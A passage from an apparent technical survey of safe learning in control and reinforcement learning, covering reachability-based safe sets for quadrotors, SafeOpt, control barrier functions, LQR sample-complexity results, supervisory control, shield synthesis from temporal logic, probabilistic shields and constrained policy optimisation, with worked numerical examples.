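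The proofs also covered few of the systems that engineers cared about. Bradtke noted in the early 1990s that convergence results for this family of methods applied only to systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps. This excluded systems such as robot arms, whose angles and speeds are continuous. Neuro-dynamic programming, which combines dynamic programming with neural networks or other approximations of the value function, was an attempt to close this gap. Its standard text is a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, which Barto recommends in *Reinforcement Learning* to readers who want the mathematics in depth.

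### Free to learn inside a computed set

In the experiments of the 2000s, researchers usually kept learning machines safe with improvised precautions. A trained pilot stood ready to take over a helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty track, and a quadrotor flew inside a net. Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin used a calculation to keep the machine safe, instead of a pilot or a net.

Reachability analysis finds the states from which a controller can keep a system within its limits whatever the disturbances do. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and an adversary that chooses the disturbance. The solution is a function V(x), which gives the closest the system would ever come to its limits from state x if both sides played their best. Unlike a Lyapunov function, V should rise or hold steady. The learner can take any action while V is positive, and the safe action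 from the game takes over when V reaches zero. Simplex switches controllers in much the same way, but an engineer using Simplex starts with a particular backup controller, whereas solving the game produces both the safe set and the controller that keeps the system inside it.

Gillula's thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, applies this to a simulated pendulum and a real quadrotor. The quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in its camera's view while learning how the vehicle moved. However, the designer has to guess the worst disturbance, and a cautious guess severely limits what the learner can do. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, therefore estimated the disturbance from flight data. Their quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed the one they had tuned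 by hand, and they believed this was the first work in robotics to learn worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety.

### One loop, with a mistake in the middle

Learning the disturbance creates a new danger, because an estimate that is too small makes the safe set too large. In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, tested a method for catching such errors in flight. Their quadrotor had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 m above the floor while following a 60-second path that deliberately broke both limits. The loop ran as follows:

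1. **Model.** The equations cover altitude, vertical speed and rotor speed, including a rotor lag of 0.15 seconds. A disturbance term d(x) stands for every force that the model leaves out.
2. **Uncertainty bound.** Before any flight, d gets a wide range that is the same in every state.
3. **Safe set.** A computer solves the game for that range, which gives V and the safe action in each state.
4. **Data.** The quadrotor flies, and the safe action takes over at the edge of the set. The difference between the measured and predicted acceleration is a sample of d.
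5. **New bound.** A Gaussian process fitted to the samples gives a mean and a standard deviation in each state, and the new range is the mean plus or minus two standard deviations.
6. **New safe set.** The computer solves the game again.

As a made-up example of how the set changes, suppose the quadrotor is descending at 2 m/s and full thrust would slow it at 4 m/s² in still air. An unexpected downward push of D m/s² reduces the deceleration to 4 − D, so the quadrotor needs 2²/(2(4 − D)) metres to stop.

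| Stage | Range for d, upwards positive (m/s²) | Safe action takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | −2.0 to 2.0 | 1.50 m |
| After the first flight | −0.3 to 0.1 | 1.04 m |
| After the second flight | −0.8 to 0.0 | 1.13 m |

The middle row is too optimistic. To detect this, the quadrotor checks where each measurement falls in the current range and computes a margin, which is 1 at the centre of the range and 0 at its ends. If the range extends 0.2 on each side of its centre, a measurement of −0.29 that is 0.01 inside the range has a margin of 0.05. Akametalu and colleagues set the alarm at a margin of 0.1. When the alarm goes off, the current value of V becomes the new boundary. For example, if the quadrotor is at 1.2 m and descending at 1 m/s, its predicted lowest point is 1.06 m. After that, the safe action takes over whenever the predicted lowest point falls to 1.06 m instead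 of 0.5 m.

The real flights followed this pattern. The second flight used a set that was too large, and after five seconds the measurements came close to the edge of their range. The set shrank then and several more times, and the quadrotor stayed within it. Data from that flight produced a third set, between the first two in size. A safe set learned from data does not have to grow steadily, although earlier methods assumed it would.

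Akametalu and colleagues proved that shrinking the set is enough if the range for d is correct everywhere along at least one contour of V between the quadrotor and the original boundary. The older approach needed the range to be correct along the original boundary. Both assumptions concern states the quadrotor may not have visited, and, as in the pendulum experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, a bound of two standard deviations cannot be relied on to hold at all of those states simultaneously.

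In another test, they gave two versions of the system a range ten times too small and moved the lower limit to the height where the quadrotor touches the ground. The version without the alarm hit the ground twice, while the one with it retreated to what it calculated was the safest available state and stayed there until it had a better model.

Akametalu and colleagues also addressed a problem that Phan and colleagues later found in Neural Simplex, where a learner that never observes the effects of its unsafe actions keeps proposing them. In a simulated cart-pole task, they added a penalty of −0.002 log V to the learner's cost. The penalty is small well inside the safe set and grows without limit at the edge. The learner with the penalty learned the task sooner and needed the safety controller less often.

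Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed the method into a framework for any learning algorithm. They had a quadrotor learn to fly up and down near the ground without crashing, using a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to improve its results. Then they switched on a fan it had never encountered. With the alarm, the quadrotor backed away from the disturbed air, but without the alarm the disturbance could drive it into the ground.

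Computation limits this approach because the work needed to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a case in which four variables took three days and describes exact computation as intractable above five. Fisac and colleagues used a simple model of vertical flight and pointed to methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts. Those methods are harder to apply to a walking robot, which has dozens of tightly coupled variables.

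### SafeOpt and safe settings

Machine learning researchers studying optimisation arrived at a similar loop. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), the safe set contains settings instead of states. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best-performing setting without trying any whose performance falls below a threshold. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics, but it does need one safe setting to start from and a limit on how abruptly performance can change.

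Suppose the safety threshold is 2 and performance can change by at most 4 for each unit of a controller's gain. If tests at a gain of 1.0 show performance of at least 4.4, every gain up to 1.6 must be safe, because (4.4 − 2)/4 = 0.6. If tests at 1.6 then show performance of at least 3.2, the safe range extends to 1.9. SafeOpt divides its tests between gains that might be the best and gains that might extend the safe range. If the best gain is 3 but performance drops below 2 somewhere on the way, SafeOpt never reaches it, so Sui and colleagues guarantee only the best result reachable within the safety constraint.

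SafeOpt's first applications were film recommendation and therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied the algorithm to control engineering, where people commonly derive a first controller from a model and then tune it by hand on the real machine. In the paper, SafeOpt tuned the controller on a quadrotor, using a short flight for each test. Two of the three researchers worked in a computer science department and the third at an aerospace institute.

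SafeOpt suits controllers with a few tunable parameters. It evaluates each parameter setting over a whole flight, so it can't intervene if a quadrotor gets into trouble partway through. Reachability controllers are designed to intervene during the flight.

### Filters that correct actions

A barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. The name comes from optimisation, where a barrier is a penalty that keeps a search away from forbidden values. Control engineers adapted the idea in the 2000s, and the modern control barrier function dates from work by Wieland and Allgöwer in 2007 and by Ames and colleagues a decade later. An action is allowed if dh/dt ≥ −αh, so the system may approach the boundary only at a speed that shrinks to zero as it gets there. A filter then picks the allowed action closest to the one the learner proposed. For the cart approaching a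 wall, h can be the distance left minus the braking distance. At 2 m/s with 1.5 m left, h is 1, and with α = 1 the filter makes the cart brake at 2 m/s² or harder. At h = 0 the cart must brake at the full 4 m/s². Simplex would have left the learner in control at 1.5 m and braked at full strength later, so the filter starts braking earlier and more gently. A larger α makes it start later.

Predictive filters come from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. In 2013, Anil Aswani, Tomlin and two colleagues published a version that learned a model to improve performance but checked the constraints against a fixed model with error bounds. From 2018, Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger turned the planner into a filter for any learner. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the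 learner's proposed action, respects every limit and ends in a set already known to be safe. If it finds none, it continues with the previous plan. Black-Box Simplex also keeps a plan in reserve, but it accepts or rejects the proposed action, whereas a predictive filter can adjust it. Predictive filters avoid the large advance calculation that reachability analysis needs, but they must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

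Researchers disagreed about whether learning should supply the safety guarantee. Some added a barrier term to the cost function and used the learned value function as the safety certificate. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, object that this makes the system safe only after learning converges, which depends on conditions that nobody can verify in practice. They always run a separate barrier controller on the real system and let the learner explore in a simulation built from its current model. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) instead uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics and the certified region together. It saves computation by checking fewer points where the model is more certain.

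### The linear-quadratic regulator as a shared test

In the late 2010s, theorists in both fields returned to one of the oldest problems in optimal control, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic:

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ, with total cost Σ (sₜᵀQsₜ + aₜᵀRaₜ)

The linear quadratic regulator has continuous states and actions, as engineers need, and when the system matrices A and B are known, the Riccati equation gives the best controller exactly. Researchers can therefore measure how much worse a learned controller is. The lowest achievable cost from each state is also a Lyapunov function, so the calculation that optimizes performance, the usual goal in reinforcement learning, also establishes the stability that control engineers require. Bradtke had already applied Q-learning to this problem in the early 1990s.

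Take the simplest case, sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ with a cost of s² + a² per step. Under the controller a = −ks, the total cost starting from s = 1 is

J(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

for k between 0 and 2. The minimum is about 1.618, at k ≈ 0.618. Outside that range the state does not settle and the cost is infinite.

Sarah Dean and colleagues, including Benjamin Recht, studied the indirect approach in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017). They estimated A and B from experiments, bounded the error and designed a controller that stabilizes every model within the bound. Their theorem bounds the extra cost after a given number of experiments. In the simple case, if the learner estimates that s grows by a factor of 1.2 per step when the true factor is 1, the controller that would be best for 1.2 costs about 5% more than the optimum. If the estimate is 1.1, the extra cost is about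 1.3%. A modest amount of data is enough here because the learner has little to estimate.

The direct approach adjusts the controller itself. Maryam Fazel, Rong Ge, Sham Kakade and Mehran Mesbahi analysed it in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018). The cost is generally not a convex function of the controller's gains, so gradient descent might have got stuck at a poor solution. They proved that it reaches the best controller if it starts from a stable one and takes suitable steps. Both conditions matter for safety. From k = 1, where the slope of J is 2, a step size of 0.1 moves k to 0.8 and lowers the cost from 2 to about 1.71. From k = 1.9, where the slope is about 250, the same step size would move k to −23, where the system is highly unstable.

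Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) to compare model-based and model-free methods for readers from both control and reinforcement learning. In his examples, fitting a model took far less data than using model-free methods. He argued that a method that behaves badly on such an easy problem deserves suspicion on harder ones.

LQR favors model-based methods, though. Sutton and colleagues observed in 1991 that the choice between direct and indirect methods makes little difference to feasibility when computing a controller from a model is easy, as in linear tasks. They based their case for learning without a model on nonlinear problems. The LQR results are good evidence about how much data each approach needs on linear systems, but they have little bearing on that case.

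### A conference, surveys and reference lists

The first Learning for Dynamics and Control conference took place at MIT in May 2019. Since 2020, its proceedings have appeared in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, the series that also published SafeOpt, so control engineers who present at the conference publish where machine learning researchers already look. Recht, Tomlin and Zeilinger were among the editors of the 2020 volume.

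Lukas Hewing and colleagues, including Zeilinger, surveyed the combination of learning with model predictive control in 2020. In 2022, Lukas Brunke and colleagues in Angela Schoellig's group published *Safe Learning in Robotics*, which places methods from both fields on one three-level scale. At the lowest level, a method encourages a system to stay within its limits, for instance through a penalty. At the middle level, the system stays within them with a stated probability, and at the highest it always does. The scale allows comparison of a Lagrangian method with a reachability controller, but it ranks only the strength of a claim, and a claim at the highest level may depend on a disturbance bound that is wrong. Schoellig's group also built safe-control-gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing methods from both fields.

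A small sample of reference lists suggests that control engineers read machine learning papers more than machine learning researchers read control papers. Of the 18 references in the 2014 paper by Akametalu and colleagues, five are to machine learning conferences, journals or textbooks, including Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov paper. Fisac and colleagues discuss Geibel and Wysotzki as well as Moldovan and Abbeel, whose safety analysis they admire but whose grid worlds they consider too simple. García and Fernández largely ignored control engineering in their survey, which came out between those two papers.

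By 2019, some authors were citing both traditions. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019), for example, cites textbooks on adaptive control as well as Watkins's thesis on Q-learning. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), Kushwaha and Biron, who work in an engineering department, treat García and Fernández's survey as the earliest in the field. They call the survey by Brunke and colleagues one of the most comprehensive, but find its coverage of Lyapunov and barrier functions in reinforcement learning sparse.

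The tutorial by Vernade and colleagues brings together researchers from both communities, including Miroslav Krstic, who helped extend adaptive control to nonlinear systems in the 1990s, and Csaba Szepesvári, who worked on reinforcement learning with several criteria in 1998. Vernade and colleagues see the boundaries blurring, but in August 2026 they still write that "a significant gap persists between the two communities". Surveys and tutorials are written to connect fields, so their reference lists probably make the two fields look closer than the reference lists of ordinary papers would.

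### What each side assumes

| | Control engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | Approximate equations with bounds on the error | Often none, or a simulator to practise in |
| States | Continuous from the start | Finite in the early proofs, continuous with neural networks later |
| Proof | The system stays stable or within limits, given the assumptions | The estimates converge, or the loss shrinks with more data |
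| Success | A guarantee for the physical system | A better score on a shared benchmark |

These are tendencies, and much of the work in this section does not fit them. Vernade and colleagues attribute the tendencies to each field's origins. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators that allow millions of trials, often without safety limits, while control engineers worked on physical plants, where data are scarce and a failure can destroy the equipment.

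Control engineers start from the fact that any guarantee about the future requires some knowledge of cause and effect. Fisac and colleagues argue that a robot's designer always has some of this knowledge, so ignoring it gains nothing. Training in a simulator doesn't remove the need for it, because a real robot always differs a little from its simulation, and neural network policies can fail after small changes in conditions. A benchmark score measures a policy's performance only in the conditions tested.

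Machine learning researchers can answer that a guarantee also covers only the conditions someone specified. The quadrotor that hit the ground twice was running a method with a safety proof, but the proof assumed a disturbance range that was ten times too small. Wang and Chapman, who credit worst-case methods with tremendous success in aerospace, recommend them only where the bounds are known with enough certainty and don't change unexpectedly. Many tasks also have no simple equations or reference trajectory, and exact reachability analysis becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. Sutton later argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods backed by more computation eventually beat those built on human expertise.

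Vernade and colleagues try to combine reinforcement learning and adaptive control in one system. They test it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that is a standard benchmark in reinforcement learning. A learner chooses how each joint should move, with no gait specified in advance, and an adaptive controller makes the joints follow. In a separate demonstration on a single joint-like system, they cut the friction to a hundredth of its value partway through, and the adaptive controller quickly retuned itself and kept tracking. They report that the combination runs well and keeps adapting as the dynamics change. The stability theory applies to the tracking, under its own assumptions, but does not guarantee that the movements chosen by the learner are safe. A robot working near people would therefore still need a filter or a backup between the learner and the controller.

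## Shields synthesised from formal specifications

Researchers in formal methods start with a written rule about what must never happen, rather than with the equations of motion that control engineers use to design their filters. A program then uses the rule and a simplified model of the agent's environment to build a shield, which blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The term "shield" dates from 2015, but the idea of computing such a component came from control engineering more than thirty years earlier.

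### Supervisors and monitors

In 1982, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham proposed a control theory for systems that change in discrete steps, such as factories, road traffic and databases. Their main paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), describes such a system by the sequences of events it can generate. A supervisor observes the events and can prevent only some of them.

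One example in Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) is a machine that is idle, working or broken down. Suppose the machine drops each finished part into a bin with room for one. The supervisor can stop the machine from starting, but it can't stop a running machine from dropping its part. To keep the bin from overflowing, the supervisor must forbid a start while the bin is full.

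A supervisor could meet the specification by never letting any machine start, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. They proved that a single least restrictive supervisor exists if it can observe every event. Computing this supervisor is harder for large systems, because the number of joint states multiplies with each added machine. Ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million joint states.

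Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that computer scientists dismissed the theory as trivial, while control engineers dismissed it as impractical. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper was published only by the third journal it was submitted to. Arnold and Nivat had published related ideas in computer science in 1980, but the two groups did not learn of each other's work until 1992.

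Computer scientists developed runtime enforcement for similar purposes. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes three versions. Schneider's halts a program when it violates a rule, Ligatti and co-workers' suppresses or inserts actions, and Falcone and co-workers' holds actions back until the run is clearly safe. None of these suits a system that must respond at every step. For example, a car would keep moving after Schneider's version halted the program driving it.

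Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) applied formal verification to agents that learn. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton. The plan must pass a check by a model checker, which searches all reachable states for violations, before the agent starts work and again each time learning changes it. In Gordon's running example, one Mars rover collects samples, another carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. Checking a rule about how they cooperate requires combining their plans, and the size of the combined plan grows exponentially with the number of agents.

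Gordon therefore focused on speeding up the repeated checks. Some kinds of change provably can't break certain classes of rule, so they need no new check. For other changes, Gordon's algorithms recheck only part of the plan, and one of them was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan. But the method needs a plan that a model checker can analyse, which rules out large neural networks. A shield avoids this problem by checking individual actions without analysing the policy that produced them.

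### A shield for hardware

Bloem and colleagues designed the first shields for digital circuits. A complex circuit can be too large for a model checker, and generating a correct circuit automatically requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the circuit is to build. The group proposed enforcing only a few critical rules while the circuit runs, so that engineers could certify the small shield instead of the whole design.

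One example is a shield for traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. To enforce the third rule, the shield must store the previous state of the lights.

A shield that always shows red to everyone would satisfy all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues also required minimum interference. The shield may change the circuit's output only when necessary, and for at most k steps after each violation. If another violation occurs within those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes. Their program generated a shield for the traffic light in a fraction of a second, but generation time can grow exponentially with the size of the specification, so the method is practical only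 for a small set of rules.

### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learning systems. In one of their examples, the learner opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. It tries to save energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds.

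Temporal logic expresses the rule for opening the valve as

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and a step lasts one second. So whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for the following two steps.

This is a safety property, meaning every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. "The tank eventually becomes full" isn't a safety property, because a tank that is not yet full might still fill. Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties.

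The construction has five steps:

1. Translate the rules into an automaton that reads the run step by step and enters an error state at a violation. For the valve rule, it counts the seconds since the last change.
2. Write an abstraction of the tank. Each second, an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres, a closed valve adds nothing, and the outflow removes between 0 and 1 litre. The abstraction contains no probabilities and no information about energy.
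3. Combine the two into a game between the environment, which chooses how the water level changes, and the system, which chooses the valve setting. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can avoid an error forever, whatever the environment does.
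5. In each state, allow only the actions that are certain to keep the game inside the winning region.

To find the winning region, a program works backwards from the errors. Measured in whole litres, the tank may hold at most 99. At 98 litres with a valve that must stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100, so the program removes that state. It then has to remove 96 litres with two seconds to go, and 94 litres with three. The shield must therefore block the learner from opening the valve at 94 litres or more. When the level is low, closing the valve for three seconds could lose 3 litres, so the valve has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds for their shield.

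This game is the finite-state counterpart of the continuous-state game that control engineers solve to find a quadrotor's safe set. It also resembles Ramadge and Wonham's search for the least restrictive supervisor. But Alshiekh and colleagues cite neither Ramadge and Wonham nor Gordon among their paper's 24 references, nor any work on the Simplex architecture.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a positive chance of a violation whatever the learner did next. How much the shield blocks therefore depends on how precise the abstraction is. If the engineer knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 84 litres, because another 15 litres could flow in over three seconds.

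### Before the choice or after it

The shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A shield that acts before, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the learner a list of safe actions. The learner's problem is then an ordinary MDP with some actions removed, so algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge. The learner may also need to observe the shield's state, since the allowed actions at a given water level depend on when the valve last changed.

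In the second arrangement, the learner proposes an action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even with a policy that can't be retrained. When the shield replaces an action during training, Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer assign the proposed action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees a final policy that is safe without the shield, so the shield must stay on permanently. Phan and colleagues found the same weakness in learners trained on a backup controller's actions.

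The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the first safe one. If the shield rejects several actions, the learner can update its estimates for all of them at once.

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification during both learning and execution. This is stricter than García and Fernández's definition, which says "and/or" instead of "and". A shield can meet the stricter requirement from the first step because it doesn't have to learn the specification.

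They tested shields in four domains, one of which had two grid worlds:

| Environment | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Only unshielded learners had negative rewards |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Only one shielded version found the best path |
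| Simulated car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any divers | Not reported | The shielded learner kept the rules and scored about the same |
| Water tank | Level and valve rules | Under 1 s | The shielded learners found the best policy sooner |

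In the larger grid, the successful learner ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. Learners that received penalties or proposed only one action at a time settled on worse paths.

These experiments show that a correct shield need not slow learning, but they do not test what happens when the model is wrong. The abstractions of the two grids were exact. In Seaquest, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner had only the screen images. A real submarine would have to measure those quantities, and the measurements could be wrong.

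### Shields that tolerate some risk

For the robot with two routes, a shield for the rule "never fall" removes the short route before the first trip because that route can end in a fall, whether the probability is 0.05 or one in a million. If the long route could also end in a fall, the winning region would be empty and no such shield would exist.

A shield can instead allow any action whose risk is at most some threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot may take the short route on every trip. A limit on the average number of falls works differently:

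| Requirement | Trips on the short route | Average reward | Falls per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield: never fall | None | 8 | 0 |
| Shield: at most a 0.02 chance on each trip | None | 8 | 0 |
| Limit: at most 0.02 falls per trip on average | 40% | 8.6 | 0.02 |
| Shield: at most a 0.05 chance on each trip | All | 9.5 | 0.05 |

The constrained MDP sets one budget for all trips together, but the shield checks each trip separately, so it either always allows the short route or never does.

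Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold. In each state, their shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A relative rule always leaves at least one action, whereas an absolute threshold could block everything in a state where every choice is dangerous. But the long route's risk is zero, so for any δ above 0 this shield blocks the short route. If the long route had a risk of 0.02, the shield would allow the short one at δ = 0.4 or below.

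The risk of an action here is the lowest probability of a violation still achievable after taking it. This can be far too optimistic. Suppose the robot makes a trip every day and an absolute threshold of 0.05 applies to its risk over the next 20 days. Taking the short route today has a risk of 0.05 if the robot takes the long route from then on. The calculation is the same every day, so the shield always allows the short route. If the robot takes it each time, the chance of at least one fall in 20 days is 64%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A shield could assume the worst later choices instead, but it might then leave the learner with no allowed action.

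They tested their shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The shield's model includes only the positions of the player and the ghosts, because the dots affect the score but not the danger. This reduces the number of states in one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The shield looks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model accumulate over longer periods.

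| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 min | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 min | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 min | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

These results come from 300 training games. The shield improved the score in every maze, but a game ends only when the player collects all the dots or a ghost catches the player, so every game the player didn't win ended in capture. That happened in 16% of the shielded games in the smallest maze and nearly all of those in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to avoid being surrounded.

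In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

The learners in both tests were simple. The Pac-Man learner used only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving a short-sighted learner a model and ten steps of lookahead. A learner that could plan ahead by itself would probably gain less.

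### Permissive strategies and proofs

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) combined specifications with learning without using a shield. Their method, in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first computes a permissive strategy, which allows many or all of the ways to satisfy the specification against an adversarial environment. A learner then searches the behaviours this strategy allows for the one that performs best. They proved that the result is both correct and optimal for one class of specifications; for others, it is still correct but may not be optimal.

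Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) found in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* that, under probabilistic safety limits, policies that are individually safe can become unsafe when a learner is free to mix their choices. Suppose the two-route robot makes two trips and its total chance of falling must be at most 5%. It can meet this limit by taking the short route on either trip, but not on both. A permissive strategy that allows the short route on each trip lets the robot take it twice, with a 9.75% chance of a fall.

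Ehlers and Topcu later worked on shielding with Alshiekh, and Junges worked on probabilistic shields with Jansen. Alshiekh and colleagues list two advantages of shields over the earlier methods. A shield can work with neural networks, which Wen's method can't, and the computation depends on the rule and a rough abstraction of the system rather than its every detail.

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer used theorem proving instead of games. The engineer writes equations for the system and a control program, then proves that the program keeps the system safe, a process that *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes. For the cart approaching a wall, such a proof could show that accelerating is safe whenever

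vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

where v is the speed, a the acceleration, b the braking deceleration, T the time between checks and d the distance to the wall. With the earlier numbers, the left-hand side is 0.94 m. One proof covers all positive values of these quantities, whereas a finite game would have to divide them into a grid.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer let a learner choose freely among verified actions as long as its observations fit the model. If the observations stop fitting, the learner stops optimising for efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model covers. They proved that this preserves the safety guarantee and tested it on a simple model of adaptive cruise control.

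A mismatch between the observations and the model may be detected too late to prevent an accident. On the wet floor where the cart's backup controller failed, the observations would start to differ from the model's predictions only once the cart braked.

### A correct rule and a wrong model

Researchers in formal methods began with specifications because their field already judged programs and circuits against written requirements. Many safety rules are also easier to state than to turn into rewards. A designer can write "never run a red light" without deciding how many minutes of travel time a violation is worth. The learner is then left to work out how to drive smoothly. Jansen and colleagues cite a result that rewards cannot capture every temporal logic requirement.

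A shield built from a formal specification can still fail if its model of the environment is wrong. The shield allows the valve to be opened at 93 litres, but this can raise the level to 100.5 if the tank's inflow reaches 2.5 litres per second. Any behaviour outside the abstraction also counts as a win for the system in the game, because the system only has to be correct in environments that fit the abstraction. After such a mismatch, the shield permits every action, including leaving the valve open. Fulton and Platzer's learner, by contrast, tries to return to conditions that fit its model.

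*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also by Fulton and Platzer, extends their earlier guarantees to settings with several possible models and introduces ways to update a model without losing the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) deals with noisy sensors. Its shields adjust the policy's probabilities to make it safer, rather than rejecting actions. The adjustment is differentiable, so standard deep learning methods can train through it. One simple way to adjust a policy is to multiply each action's probability by its chance of being safe and rescale. A two-route robot that chose each route half the time would still take the short one on 49% of trips, so this kind of shield reduces risk without enforcing a limit.

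Others have tried to learn the model as well as the policy. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses the case where no model is available at the start. Three papers on shielding appeared between May and August 2026: *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first two cite work from control engineering, such as reachability analysis and the survey of safe learning in robotics by Brunke and colleagues.

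If a shield relies on a learned model, the robot must risk falling to learn which routes are safe, which shields were meant to prevent. Until the robot has fallen, it would estimate the short route's risk as zero, and a shield built from that estimate would allow the route even under the rule "never fall". A more careful shield would use an upper bound on the risk. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.05, the robot would need to make 59 trips in a row without a fall before the shield could certify the route.

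## Constrained policy optimisation with deep networks

A shield needs a model of where each action can lead, and reachability analysis needs equations that a computer can solve. Both methods become impractical for a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables, the kind of machine researchers were training with deep networks by 2017. A CMDP requires much less, because the learner can estimate the expected safety cost from sampled runs, just as it estimates the expected return.

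The CMDP also works with existing algorithms, which is one reason for its popularity according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). If reward and cost share a discount factor, any algorithm that maximises reward can also maximise the penalised reward r − λc.

### How much a small change can cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep a neural network policy within its cost limit throughout training. CPO changes the policy in small steps and predicts how each step will affect the policy's cost before taking it.

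The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s minus the expected future cost of following the old policy there. To get the new policy's exact cost, one would average these advantages over the states that the new policy visits, which requires running it. CPO averages over the states that the old policy visited instead. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error:

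J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a) + (2γε/(1 − γ)) D(s)]

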